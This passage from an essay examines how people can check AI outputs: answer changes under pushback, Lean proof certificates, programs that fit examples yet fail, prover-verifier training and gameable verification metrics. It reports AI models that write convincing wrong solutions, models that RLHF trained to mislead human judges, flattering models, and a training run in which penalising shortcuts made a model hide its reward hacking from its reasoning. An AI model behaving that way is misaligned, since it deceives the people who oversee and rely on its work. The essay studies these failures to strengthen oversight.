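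| Model and question set | Accuracy before | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 70.5% | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 59.0% | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 85.9% | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |
| OLMo-2 7B, ARC | 76.6% | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

Neither change for OLMo was statistically significant. Each question had four options, so a model that switched at random would correct at most about a third of its wrong answers. The Qwen models corrected more than that, which suggests that they benefited from reconsidering. When Lee limited their replies to 96 tokens, they corrected far fewer mistakes and pushback no longer raised their accuracy.

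If *a* is the model's accuracy, *k* the share of right answers it abandons and *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects, pushback raises accuracy only when

*a* < *c*/(*c* + *k*).

For Qwen3-4B on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, the limit is about 76%. More accurate models have more right answers that pushback could turn into wrong ones. If a model that was right 95% of the time changed its answers under pushback at the same rates, its accuracy would fall by about 11 points. Larger models may respond differently, so that figure is only an illustration.

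The benefit also seems to depend on the type of question. *Not One Belief* (2026), which studied short factual answers, found that challenges without a reason made models abandon correct answers but didn't fix wrong ones. Thinking longer may let a model correct a reasoning error, but it won't supply a missing fact, such as a date.

Making a model less likely to change its answers isn't an easy solution. When Lee instructed Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, it still abandoned right answers about as often as before. Altering the model's internal activity stopped it from abandoning right answers, but it then corrected only 1.5% of its wrong ones, down from 13.8%. Lee ran these tests with short replies or none, so the results might differ for models with room to reason.

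Asking users for reasons doesn't solve the problem either, because models can accept bad ones. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested three ways of giving models a wrong suggestion. Giving them a mistaken solution written by another model did the most damage, cutting performance by 34% on average, compared with 11% and 7% for the other two methods. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the strongest models without misleading suggestions but were highly vulnerable to these solutions, while Gemini 3 Flash was the most robust.

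When a model changes a wrong answer to a right one after a challenge, that doesn't prove it responds to good reasons. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) counts these corrections separately from changes from right to wrong, but its challenges use invented evidence for both right and wrong answers, so a model can correct its answer because of a fabricated citation. A better test of contestability would pair sound arguments against wrong answers with equally fluent but unsound arguments against right ones, and compare how often each changed the model's answer.

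Users also need to know whether the system has accepted their challenge. In Lee's test on MMLU, OLMo opened 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right", but abandoned only about 20% of its correct answers. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) argues that models often correct users while also hedging or affirming what the users said, so users may keep a false belief despite the correction.

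## Can AI work be delivered in a form that is cheap to check?

When a user challenges a chatbot's answer, the chatbot usually decides whether the objection succeeds. For some kinds of work, the question can instead be settled by a separate, much simpler check, which the recipient can run without trusting the system that did the work. Along with its answer, the system provides a certificate to check, such as the highlighted path through Fok and Weld's maze. Mathematicians have taken this idea furthest.

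### How Lean checks a proof

In 2013 the mathematician Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the argument eventually ran to more than 500 pages. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that formal proofs are meant for cases like this. A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can check each one. A computer had checked Helfgott's proof this way by November 2026.

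Many mathematicians and AI companies write formal proofs in Lean, a programming language. They state a theorem formally and then prove it, often using software that fills in routine steps. That software can be complicated and may contain bugs, but Lean checks the finished proof with a small core program, the kernel, which accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms, definitions and earlier theorems. The kernel doesn't have to find the proof or judge whether it sounds plausible, so it can be far simpler than the AI system that wrote the proof. A reader who trusts the kernel doesn't need to read the proof to know that it is valid.

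A longer proof then takes the computer more work to check but adds hardly any work for the reader. In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude took 11 days to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean code. The result, described in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026), is more code than anyone could realistically read. By November, according to Quanta Magazine, Anthropic could do the same job in 30 hours.

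AI companies now publish new theorems with Lean proofs too. On 18 October 2026, an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The Lean version was ready the next day, and OpenAI released both a week later with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about two similar calculations on a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. A computer can calculate the determinant quickly, but the proofs show that the permanent needs a number of additions and multiplications that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the accompanying Lean proofs certify the result well beyond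 what a journal would normally demand.

Peer review lets mistakes through. While formalising the classification of finite simple groups, a result spread over tens of thousands of pages, the startup Axiom Math found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. AI-written papers contain mistakes too. OpenAI published 722 of them in October, about 45% with some Lean code. Three have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. Three retractions are too few to compare papers with and without Lean code, but a wrong sign in the middle of an argument is the kind of error Lean's kernel would catch.

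### What the formal statement means

Lean's kernel can check that a formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms, but not that the statement means what the author intended. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, treats these as separate questions.

A small mistake in a definition can make a hard theorem trivial. Suppose someone formalised Helfgott's theorem with a definition of "prime" that accidentally included every odd number. Any odd number above 5 is the sum of 1, 1 and another odd number, so the proof would take one line. Lean would accept it, and the file would still appear to prove a famous result.

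Anyone who uses a theorem also needs to know its conditions. The VP ≠ VNP proofs do not cover number systems of "characteristic 2", in which adding and subtracting are the same operation. The permanent and the determinant are identical in those systems, so the permanent is easy to calculate.

A formal theorem may also cover less than the paper published with it. In December 2026, OpenAI released six papers about the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which holds that any four-dimensional space with the same topology as a sphere is also equivalent to it in a stricter, smooth sense. The accompanying Lean proof establishes that at least one counterexample exists, which is enough to refute the conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the formal theorem doesn't cover the papers' further claim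 that there are infinitely many counterexamples. The Lean proof also takes a different route from the lead paper, so it confirms that paper's main conclusion but not its argument.

Reading a theorem's formal statement takes much less work than reading its proof. For a set of OpenAI results from August 2026, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* counts twelve formal statements to read instead of 249 pages. The actual difference in work is smaller, because a reader also has to understand the definitions behind each statement. At the time, only AI agents had reviewed the material.

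This reading takes expertise that few people have. In May 2026, Meta claimed to have formalised 26 mathematics textbooks, but the output was full of errors. Anthropic's version of Fermat's Last Theorem held up. In both cases, the public depended on specialists to check the work.

Even when a statement is correct and its proof is valid, mathematicians still have work to do, because a certificate can show that a theorem is true without helping anyone understand why. OpenAI describes its manuscripts as "raw research data" and has asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

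### Trust in the checker

The kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed one that let a malicious program running alongside the kernel make it accept a supposed proof of any statement, even a false one. Patrick Hulin found the bug with the help of an OpenAI model, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026). Such a program could already cheat in cruder ways, so the bug created no new danger for people who followed the recommended procedure for suspicious proofs.

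That procedure is the strictest of four checks in the manual.

| Check | What it catches | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's editor marks the theorem as proved | Unfinished proofs and honest bugs in helper software | The imported files, the axioms and the meaning of the statement |
| The user lists the axioms behind the theorem | Gaps in earlier results and extra assumptions | Honest authors and the meaning of the statement |
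| A separate tool, lean4checker, replays the stored proof | Some bugs in Lean and simple attempts to bypass the kernel | That the authors aren't cunningly malicious, and the meaning of the statement |
| A tool called comparator rebuilds the proof in isolation and compares its theorem with a trusted copy | Code that alters the theorem or interferes with the checking | The kernel, the tool, the isolation and the trusted copy |

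For every row in the table, a person still has to check what the statement means. Comparator makes this step explicit, since someone has to write or approve the trusted copy of the statement before the tool can use it.

The manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately deceptive ones, because an AI system may find a way to pass the check without proving the theorem. Xena argues that a claim to have checked an AI-written proof in Lean therefore means little until someone runs further tests, and that nobody had yet done so systematically for OpenAI's October papers. Using more than one checker also helps, because two separately written programs are unlikely to share a bug. Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Claude's proof of the hypothesis, the most famous problem about prime numbers, passed two independent verifiers.

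### Proofs and tests for software

Programmers can also prove that code has certain properties. This used to take experts years, but Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. While doing so, it found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

A proof about a program covers every possible input, but only for the property somebody chose to state. A proof that a program never reads memory it shouldn't, for example, doesn't show that the program's output is right. The woman with the tax assistant could get a proof that her total follows from the entries on her return, but it wouldn't show that she was entitled to each deduction.

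Most software comes with tests instead, which run the program on particular inputs and compare the results with known answers. If a program fails on a share *p* of cases, the chance that it passes *n* randomly chosen tests is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

A tax program that gets 1% of returns wrong would pass 100 tests about 37% of the time. It would take 299 tests to bring that chance below 5%. This assumes that the tests resemble the returns people file and that the expected answers are correct. Running 299 tests takes almost no effort, but someone first has to work out the right answers.

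### Programs that fit the examples and are still wrong

For many tasks the only available tests are a few examples, and a program can pass them all without capturing the right rule. In *The Price of an Explanation*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens and what is lost by requiring a program when an answer alone would do.

They used the 120 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to recolour every plus-shaped yellow cluster light blue.

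Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash either gave the finished grid directly or wrote a program to produce it. A user without the answer key can't check a grid given directly, but can run a program on the worked examples to see whether it reproduces them. In some runs, the researchers also used an evolutionary search, which alters and recombines the model's programs and keeps the best. Every method had two attempts at each new grid.

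| | Puzzles solved, of 120 |
|---|---|
| Grids given directly | 93 |
| Best program-writing method | 68 |
| At least one program-writing method | 72 |
| Only by giving grids directly | 28 |
| Only by writing programs | 7 |

The programs in the table used a special vocabulary of 91 functions. When the researchers also allowed ordinary Python, the number of puzzles solved by at least one program-writing method rose from 72 to 81. But the model could still directly solve 21 puzzles that no program-writing method solved.

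The direct method scored 93 using about 17 model calls per puzzle, while the programs had at most 16. Programs also did worse on small budgets. With partial credit for puzzles that had several new grids, direct answers scored about 64 with 1.4 calls per puzzle. To match that, programs needed about 5 calls with evolutionary search and 10 with sampling alone.

The model usually found a program that fitted the examples. It found one for 106 puzzles, but the program gave the correct solution for at most 68 of these, so it failed on the new grid for at least 38. Of the 28 puzzles that only the direct method solved, 27 had a program that fitted the examples but failed on the new grid.

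Suppose the examples in a simpler puzzle turn 1 into 2 and 2 into 4. Doubling the number fits both examples, and so does raising 2 to the power of the number. But for an input of 3, doubling gives 6 and the power gives 8. Running the two programs on the examples can't show which rule the puzzle's author had in mind.

Passing the check is weaker evidence than it looks. Among puzzles with a program that fit the examples, the program led to a solution on at most 64% of them, whereas the unchecked grids were right on 78% of all the puzzles. Failing the check was much more informative, since at most two programs in each batch of 120 trials got the new grid right after failing an example.

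Better selection would have helped only a little. When the model wrote 16 programs per puzzle, at least one fitted the examples on 102 to 106 puzzles, and at least one both fitted the examples and was right about the new grid on 71 or 72. The system submitted a correct program on 61 to 64. Perfect selection would have solved 8 to 11 more puzzles, but on about 30 others, every program that fitted the examples was wrong about the new grid. When a search had hit its limits, quadrupling them changed no outcome.

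The check did save computing time, because a system that writes programs can stop when it has one that fits the examples, while a system that gives only grids can't detect when it has finished. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues let the system stop once it had two programs that fitted every example but gave different answers for the new grid. The table shows how much of its budget the system left unused.

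| Maximum model calls per puzzle | Sampling only | With evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 15% |
| 8 | 23% | 36% |
| 16 | 38% | 49% |

With sampling, scores stayed within two puzzles of the full-budget score. Stopping at the first program that fit would have saved 73% of the largest budget but solved ten fewer puzzles, because that program was often wrong.

The check also guided the evolutionary search, which needed no further calls to the model. Starting from two of the model's programs, the search solved about nine more puzzles than were solved by submitting those programs unchanged. It typically took seven seconds per puzzle. It solved no puzzles when it started without programs from the model.

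These figures come mainly from one model and one kind of puzzle. The puzzles are public, so the model may have seen some in training, which could have helped it answer without working out the rule. With a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, direct answers still led by more than 30 puzzles at every budget. The researchers didn't test having the model answer first and then write a program to explain that answer, which might keep more of the accuracy.

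They also applied the method to programs that correct errors in quantum computers, where a much stronger check was available. They scored each finished program once, on 200,000 simulated cases they hadn't used to develop it. A program can't do well on that many new cases by fitting a handful of examples. Readable code also helped. When the researchers rewrote a standard program in their restricted vocabulary, they noticed a setting that the original software didn't offer, and using it cut the error rate from 47.7% to 5.2%.

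### Solutions trained to be easy to follow

When no program can check the work, a person has to read it, and AI training can make that harder. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes a model trained on school mathematics problems and rewarded only for correct final answers. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

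The researchers then trained the model to write solutions that a much weaker model could check. They called the stronger model the prover and the weaker one the verifier, and repeated two steps over several rounds:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the "sneaky" role, it earns reward for convincing solutions that are wrong.

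The next verifier trains on solutions from the earlier provers, including the sneaky ones, so it learns to reject the kinds of wrong solutions that earlier verifiers accepted. Later sneaky provers generally needed more training to find a wrong solution that would pass.

Solutions written for a weak model also suited hurried people, roughly as hoped. Over the rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they did about as well as they had with the original, untrained model's solutions, and the prover was much better at mathematics. The method therefore preserved legibility that ordinary training would have destroyed, but it did not make solutions clearer than they had been at the start.

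The contractors also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, whose flaws grew subtler with each round. Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result came from a pilot study with design flaws. If the result holds, a solution that is easy to follow can still contain an error that a quick reader misses.

The method also depended on the verifier's size, and worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller than the smallest in that range, and a verifier as large as the prover led to solutions that were accurate but hard for people to follow. The method also needs problems with known answers, at least for training, and the experiments covered only school mathematics.

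Readable solutions were also less accurate, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the prover trained to be checkable solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the one trained only to be correct.

Training a model to write solutions that are easy to check can make it less accurate. Kim and Lee tried to avoid this loss by dividing the work between two models, as Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. They trained a solver only to get the right answer, and a translator to rewrite the solution so that a weaker verifier can check it, without changing the final answer.

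| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. The 22.3% may exaggerate the older method's loss of accuracy, because that model couldn't reason privately before writing its solution, which Kim and Lee think may have contributed to its low score. They used small, old models on school mathematics.

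A faithful translator also repeats the solver's mistakes, and the solver was wrong on 43% of the problems. The translations became shorter and better structured during training, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people could use them to find those mistakes.

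## Can a verification objective be gamed as a trust target can?

A model can learn to write wrong solutions that pass a check. Goodhart's law applies to design objectives too, because a company that keeps adjusting a system to raise a score tends to find the easiest way to raise it. For a trust score, the easiest way is often to reassure users. Reassurance does much less to raise a true verification score, but companies can rarely measure verification directly, and the measures they use instead are easier to game.

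### Meeting a trust target by chance

Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Its designers set a calibration target that users should accept 70% of its answers. A user who accepts 70 answers at random meets the target. On average, this user makes 58 correct judgements, accepting 49 right answers and rejecting 9 wrong ones. A user who accepts every answer misses the target but makes 70 correct judgements.

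| User | Right answers accepted, of 70 | Wrong answers accepted, of 30 | Correct judgements, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spots every error | 70 | 0 | 100 |
| Chooses at random | 49 | 21 | 58 |
| Falls for every error | 40 | 30 | 40 |

All three users accept 70 answers. A user meets the target whenever the number of wrong answers they accept equals the number of right answers they reject, and that number can be anything from 0 to 30.

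A stricter target could require users' trust to match the reliability of each answer. That would rule out random acceptance, but it would amount to a verification target.

### A trust gap that came from the scales

A system can also change how much people trust it without changing what they can detect. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that estimates a user's trust during a task, compares it with an estimate of the system's trustworthiness, and responds when the two diverge. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks while a researcher secretly inserted flaws, corrections and explanations.

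Participants reported that structure, clarity and tone affected how reliable an answer seemed, even when its content was correct. In ten cases the chatbot added an explanation that left the correctness of its answer unchanged, and estimated trust rose in seven of them. In 25 cases the quality of its work got worse, and estimated trust didn't change in 16 of them. The numbers are small, and the researcher chose when to step in, so the changes in trust may have had other causes.

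The measurements were misleading. Every session opened with the chatbot reporting under-trust before the user had seen any answers, even though participants had rated their intention to trust it at about 5 out of 7. The chatbot's starting score for trustworthiness was 0.925, the underlying model's result on a general knowledge benchmark. The starting score for trust came from a questionnaire and averaged 0.658. To count as well calibrated, a participant would have needed to average more than 6 out of 7 on the questionnaire. Worries about privacy also raised the trust score, because the researchers hadn't reversed the scoring of those items.

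When the chatbot detected under-trust, it displayed a message that included "You can rely on it to improve efficiency." It was therefore reassuring people in response to a gap that its own scales had produced. The message had little effect (estimated trust did not change on 26 of 38 occasions), but a more persuasive system could have done harm.

A worse system could appear to improve calibration. In one session, an inserted flaw lowered the trustworthiness score to 0.730 while the user's trust score stayed at 0.658, so the gap between them shrank from 0.267 to 0.072.

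Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi conclude that a gap between two such scores can't show which side is at fault. They suggest using tasks in which people choose between options whose quality is independently known, so that a poor choice can be clearly attributed to the user.

### What reassurance can't change

A simple verification score is the share of right outputs a person accepts minus the share of wrong outputs the same person accepts. With *H* and *F* again the shares of wrong and right outputs rejected, that is

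(1 − *F*) − (1 − *H*) = *H* − *F*.

The random user accepts 70% of both right and wrong answers and scores zero, as does someone who accepts everything. If reassurance raises a person's acceptance of right and wrong answers by ten percentage points each, the score stays the same. In the CSIRO experiment, AI explanations earned the most trust, but their score was about 38 points, compared with 65 for both the full article and the passages.

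Reassurance can raise this score only when users are too suspicious. For example, a person with a sensitivity (*d′*) of 1 might reject 93% of wrong answers and 69% of right ones, a difference of 24 points. If reassurance lowers those rates to 69% and 31%, the difference rises to 38 points, but the person is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Designers should therefore also report *d′*, which is still 1.

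### Proxies for better checking

In ordinary use, nobody knows which outputs are wrong, so companies can't calculate *H* and *F* and need a proxy.

The number of citations is the easiest measure to raise, since irrelevant links count as much as useful ones. In an experiment by Ding, Facciani and colleagues, even random citations raised trust. Extra links can also make checking harder, because the user has more pages to read before finding the one that matters.

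Clicks at least record something the user did. But a designer can get more clicks by spreading the evidence over several pages or hiding the important sentence behind a button. Showing the relevant passage beside the answer would make checking easier and reduce clicks, so a team with a click target would have a reason to reject it.

Time spent is just as ambiguous. The highlighted path in a hard maze helps because it makes checking quick, so a short time can mean an efficient check or none at all, while a long time can mean that the work has become harder to check. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave experienced programmers up to ten minutes to judge whether an AI-written program was correct. They compared programs from a model before and after training meant to imitate human approval. People spent slightly longer on the trained model's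 programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but the share they judged wrongly rose from 31% to 46%.

Asking users to rate how well they can check the work has the same weakness as asking how much they trust it. A confident explanation or a "verified" badge could raise their ratings without helping them find errors. In a reading task in the same study, people judging the trained model's work marked more wrong answers as correct with full confidence.

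Seeded errors are the best of these proxies because they test what users can do. But the result depends on which errors the company plants. For example, users of a tax assistant might be good at catching arithmetic errors but poor at noticing a misread tax rule.

| Kind of error | Share users catch | Share of seeded errors | Share of real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | 95% | 90% | 10% |
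| Misread rule | 20% | 10% | 90% |

The company would report that users catch 87.5% of errors, even though they would catch only 27.5% of the real ones. This could happen without anyone cheating, because a wrong total is much easier to invent than a convincing misreading of the law.

Seeded errors can also differ from real ones in ways that nobody intended. Wen and colleagues tested a software detector that reads a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on programs from Wen and colleagues' own model, whose flaws had arisen as a side effect of training. People who practise on planted mistakes could have the same difficulty with natural ones, though this result is for software rather than human checkers.

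Finally, users who reject everything catch every seeded error. The test has to include right outputs and count how many of those users reject.

### When the system chooses the evidence

Users can check a source carefully and still learn little if the system chose it. Suppose 90% of the pages about a true claim support it, and 10% of the pages about a false claim wrongly support it. A user who thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false picks one page about it at random, and the page supports the claim. The user should now be 90% confident that the claim is true.

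But suppose a system reads 20 pages and shows the user one that supports the claim. For a true claim, it will almost always find such a page. For a false claim, if the pages make their mistakes independently, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

Seeing a supporting page should therefore raise the user's confidence from 50% to only about 53%. The user opened, read and understood the source, but the system would probably have found a supporting page whether or not the claim was true. A click count, a reading timer and a quiz on the page would all record a successful check.

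This can happen without any intention to mislead. The keyword search in the CSIRO experiment favoured passages that resembled the answer, and the evidence in the house-price experiment by Le and colleagues sometimes pointed to a wrong price. Wen and colleagues also found cases in which a model supported a wrong answer with fragments picked from the source passage. This made the answer hard to reject, even for people who compared it with the passage.

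Errors can also end up where people don't look. Before training their programming model, Wen and colleagues found that people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program they checked. The researchers then rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a person wrote. Afterwards, some passed all three to five tests a person wrote. The model also made fewer of the common mistakes that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

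Many of the puzzle programs that Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues studied failed in a similar way. The programs' training made the problem worse by rewarding them for passing the kind of test people were likely to run.

### Training on human approval

Wen and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, people rate a model's outputs, a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict the ratings, and the first model is trained to earn high predicted ratings. Whether an output is correct, whether people think it is correct, and what rating the reward model predicts are three different things. Training directly raises the predicted rating, and it raises the other two only to the extent that they correlate with that rating.

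In the reading task, people saw the model's argument for one of two answers to a question about a long passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. One version of the model was trained on a reward specific to this task, and another on general preferences from a public chatbot comparison site.

| | Reading, specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
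| Rise in human approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong outputs people rejected, before training | 59% | 53% | 70% |
| Wrong outputs people rejected, after training | 35% | 30% | 52% |
| Outputs people misjudged, before training | 43% | 41% | 31% |
| Outputs people misjudged, after training | 59% | 48% | 46% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. With the specific reward, people did worse than chance.

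Other researchers took these figures as evidence about RLHF in general. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), for example, cites the second column as a "performance illusion", in which approval rose 9.4 points while correctness fell 1.8.

That reading now looks too strong. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model in the reading task was never given the passage. The model being trained was given only the beginning, which in about 87% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut short.

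Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, using a newer model and giving both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but took the passages away again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it didn't fall as the reward rose. So missing information doesn't fully explain the original result either. They tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the part with human judges. Wen and colleagues told them that the design limited information deliberately, because human judges often have limited information too.

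The dispute is mainly about how often ordinary training produces misleading outputs, so it has less bearing on the finding that people missed more errors in the outputs of this particular training. The human judges had the passage and still rejected fewer wrong answers. A chatbot user who rates an answer without opening its sources is much like the reward model that never saw the passage. If the company trains on that rating, it rewards the chatbot for sounding right.

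Chandna and colleagues accept that this incentive exists and say it has caused problems in released products trained on user feedback. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes earlier research in which human raters tended to prefer responses that matched a user's beliefs, and training on these preferences sometimes made answers less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable.

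### A penalty that hid the problem

Training can also remove the signs of a problem without fixing it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any product, that penalized a model for taking shortcuts, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task properly. The penalty also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning, the text it produces before answering.

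Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the thoughts were no longer visible, mentions stayed about the same, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

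Something similar could happen if a company trained a chatbot to receive fewer corrections from its users. The number of corrections would fall if the chatbot made fewer mistakes, but it would also fall if the chatbot stopped showing the intermediate steps and doubts that had let users find its mistakes.

The analogy is limited because Google's penalty fell on reasoning that nobody was using to check an answer. The penalty also discouraged openness, whereas a good verification objective rewards a system for making its errors easy to see. The danger for verification is treating a lack of complaints as a sign that users have checked the work and found it sound.

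### Catching errors and getting the right answer

Even an accurate error detection rate would be an incomplete score. In an example from Fok and Weld, Avery and Blake are sorting images into 1,000 categories. On their own, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Their AI system is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let both of them tell perfectly when it is. They accept its right answers and replace its wrong ones with their own. Their final accuracy is

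Avery: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%

Blake: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%.

Both detect every error and never reject a right answer, so they would get the same verification score, although Blake gets 27 more answers wrong in every hundred. Detecting a mistake is only useful if the person can correct it or pass it to someone who can.

The detection rate also depends on what mistakes the system makes. Suppose the tax assistant makes eight arithmetic slips and two misreadings of the rules, and users catch them at the rates given earlier. On average they miss two of the ten, a detection rate of 80%. If the developers then eliminate the arithmetic slips, users miss only 1.6 errors on average, but the detection rate falls to 20%. A company with a target for that rate would have a reason to leave the obvious mistakes in.

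The usual standard, which Fok and Weld call outcome-graded reliance, is that people should accept right outputs and reject wrong ones. One objection is that nobody can apply it until the outcome is known. By this standard, a patient who went to the best doctor in the world and was unlucky made an inappropriate choice. Another objection is that it can treat identical decisions differently. If two loan applications contain the same facts and receive the same AI prediction, but one borrower repays and the other defaults, accepting the prediction counts as right in one case and wrong in the other. These objections matter most for predictions, whereas the woman with the tax assistant can find a wrong total before she files.

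They propose strategy-graded reliance instead, which measures whether a person accepts the system's output when the system is more likely to be right than the person is, given what the person knows at the time. If someone is right 60% of the time and the system is right 99.999% of the time, that person should accept the system's answer when unsure. Accepting it was still sensible even if the answer turns out to be wrong.

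Someone who knows only the system's past accuracy will defer to it every time if its record is better than their own, so the two together can't do better than the system alone. A person who also knows when the system tends to fail can do better, as photographers do when they override automatic exposure in the snow. But a company that supplies the figures for past accuracy can influence which choice looks sensible. CRiDiT's benchmark score of 0.925, for example, was little evidence of how the chatbot would perform on a legal task.

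Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance to outcome-graded reliance, but they consider the accuracy of the final decisions a better objective than either. When a system is usually right, final decisions can be accurate even if users check its work poorly, so designers also need *H* and *F*.

### Conditions that make gaming harder

A verification objective is hardest to game when the answering system doesn't control the evidence. For example, the user might have the whole document, an outside record such as a bank statement, or a separate search tool that looks for contradictions. In the 20-page example, having an independent tool pick a page at random would restore most of the value the user gets from reading it.

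Seeded errors should come from mistakes that careful audits have found in real use, in roughly the same proportions. Users shouldn't know which outputs contain them, since people may check more carefully during a test. The errors should also be hidden from the system, because a model that could detect a test case might add a warning to that answer and to no others. The test needs enough seeded errors to distinguish between designs. If users catch 40 of 50, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, which is too wide for most comparisons. Before anyone acts on the outputs, someone has to remove any seeded errors that users missed.

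Developers shouldn't train the system on the result. Where they have reliable answers, they can train it on correctness instead. When Wen and colleagues did that, the model became more accurate, and its wrong outputs misled people far less often than those of the models trained on approval. However, this finding comes from the same experimental setup that Chandna and colleagues criticise.

Keeping the score out of training isn't quite enough, because a company that tries 20 page layouts and picks the one with the best detection rate is also optimising for its set of seeded errors. The company would need to test that layout on errors it didn't use to pick the layout, preferably selected by someone outside the team.

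## What does checking cost, and when is it worth doing?

Checking takes time, and sometimes that time is worth more than the mistakes it would prevent. A simple rule compares the two. Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong, *d* the chance that a check catches the mistake, *L* the loss that catching it avoids, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose the tax assistant has a 5% chance of getting a deduction wrong, and a mistake would cost the woman $200. Comparing the deduction with her receipts takes $5 worth of her time and reveals 80% of mistakes. The check saves her 0.05 × 0.8 × $200 = $8 on average, so she should make it. If the assistant improves and gets only 2% of deductions wrong, the check saves $3.20, which is less than her time is worth. She should check only if the error rate is above about 3.1%.

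People therefore have good reason to check a more reliable system less, and this can let more mistakes through. If the assistant is wrong 5% of the time and she checks everything, 1% of her deductions are wrong when she files. If it is wrong 3% of the time and she checks nothing, 3% of her deductions are wrong. She is still better off, because her average cost per deduction, including mistakes and checking, falls from $7 to $6. But anyone who suffers from the mistakes without doing the checking is worse off.

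Checks also reject good work. If *F* is again the share of right outputs that a person rejects, and *R* is the cost of rejecting one, checking pays only when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *F* × *R*.

Suppose the woman wrongly drops 10% of her valid deductions, each worth $40. These mistakes cost her an average of 0.95 × 0.1 × $40 = $3.80 per deduction. Checking now costs $8.80, which is more than the $8 it saves even with the less reliable assistant.

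The rule assumes that she already has the assistant's work. Whether to use the assistant at all is a separate decision. It is worth using only if prompting it and checking its work take less effort than doing the work to the same standard without it.

### Law

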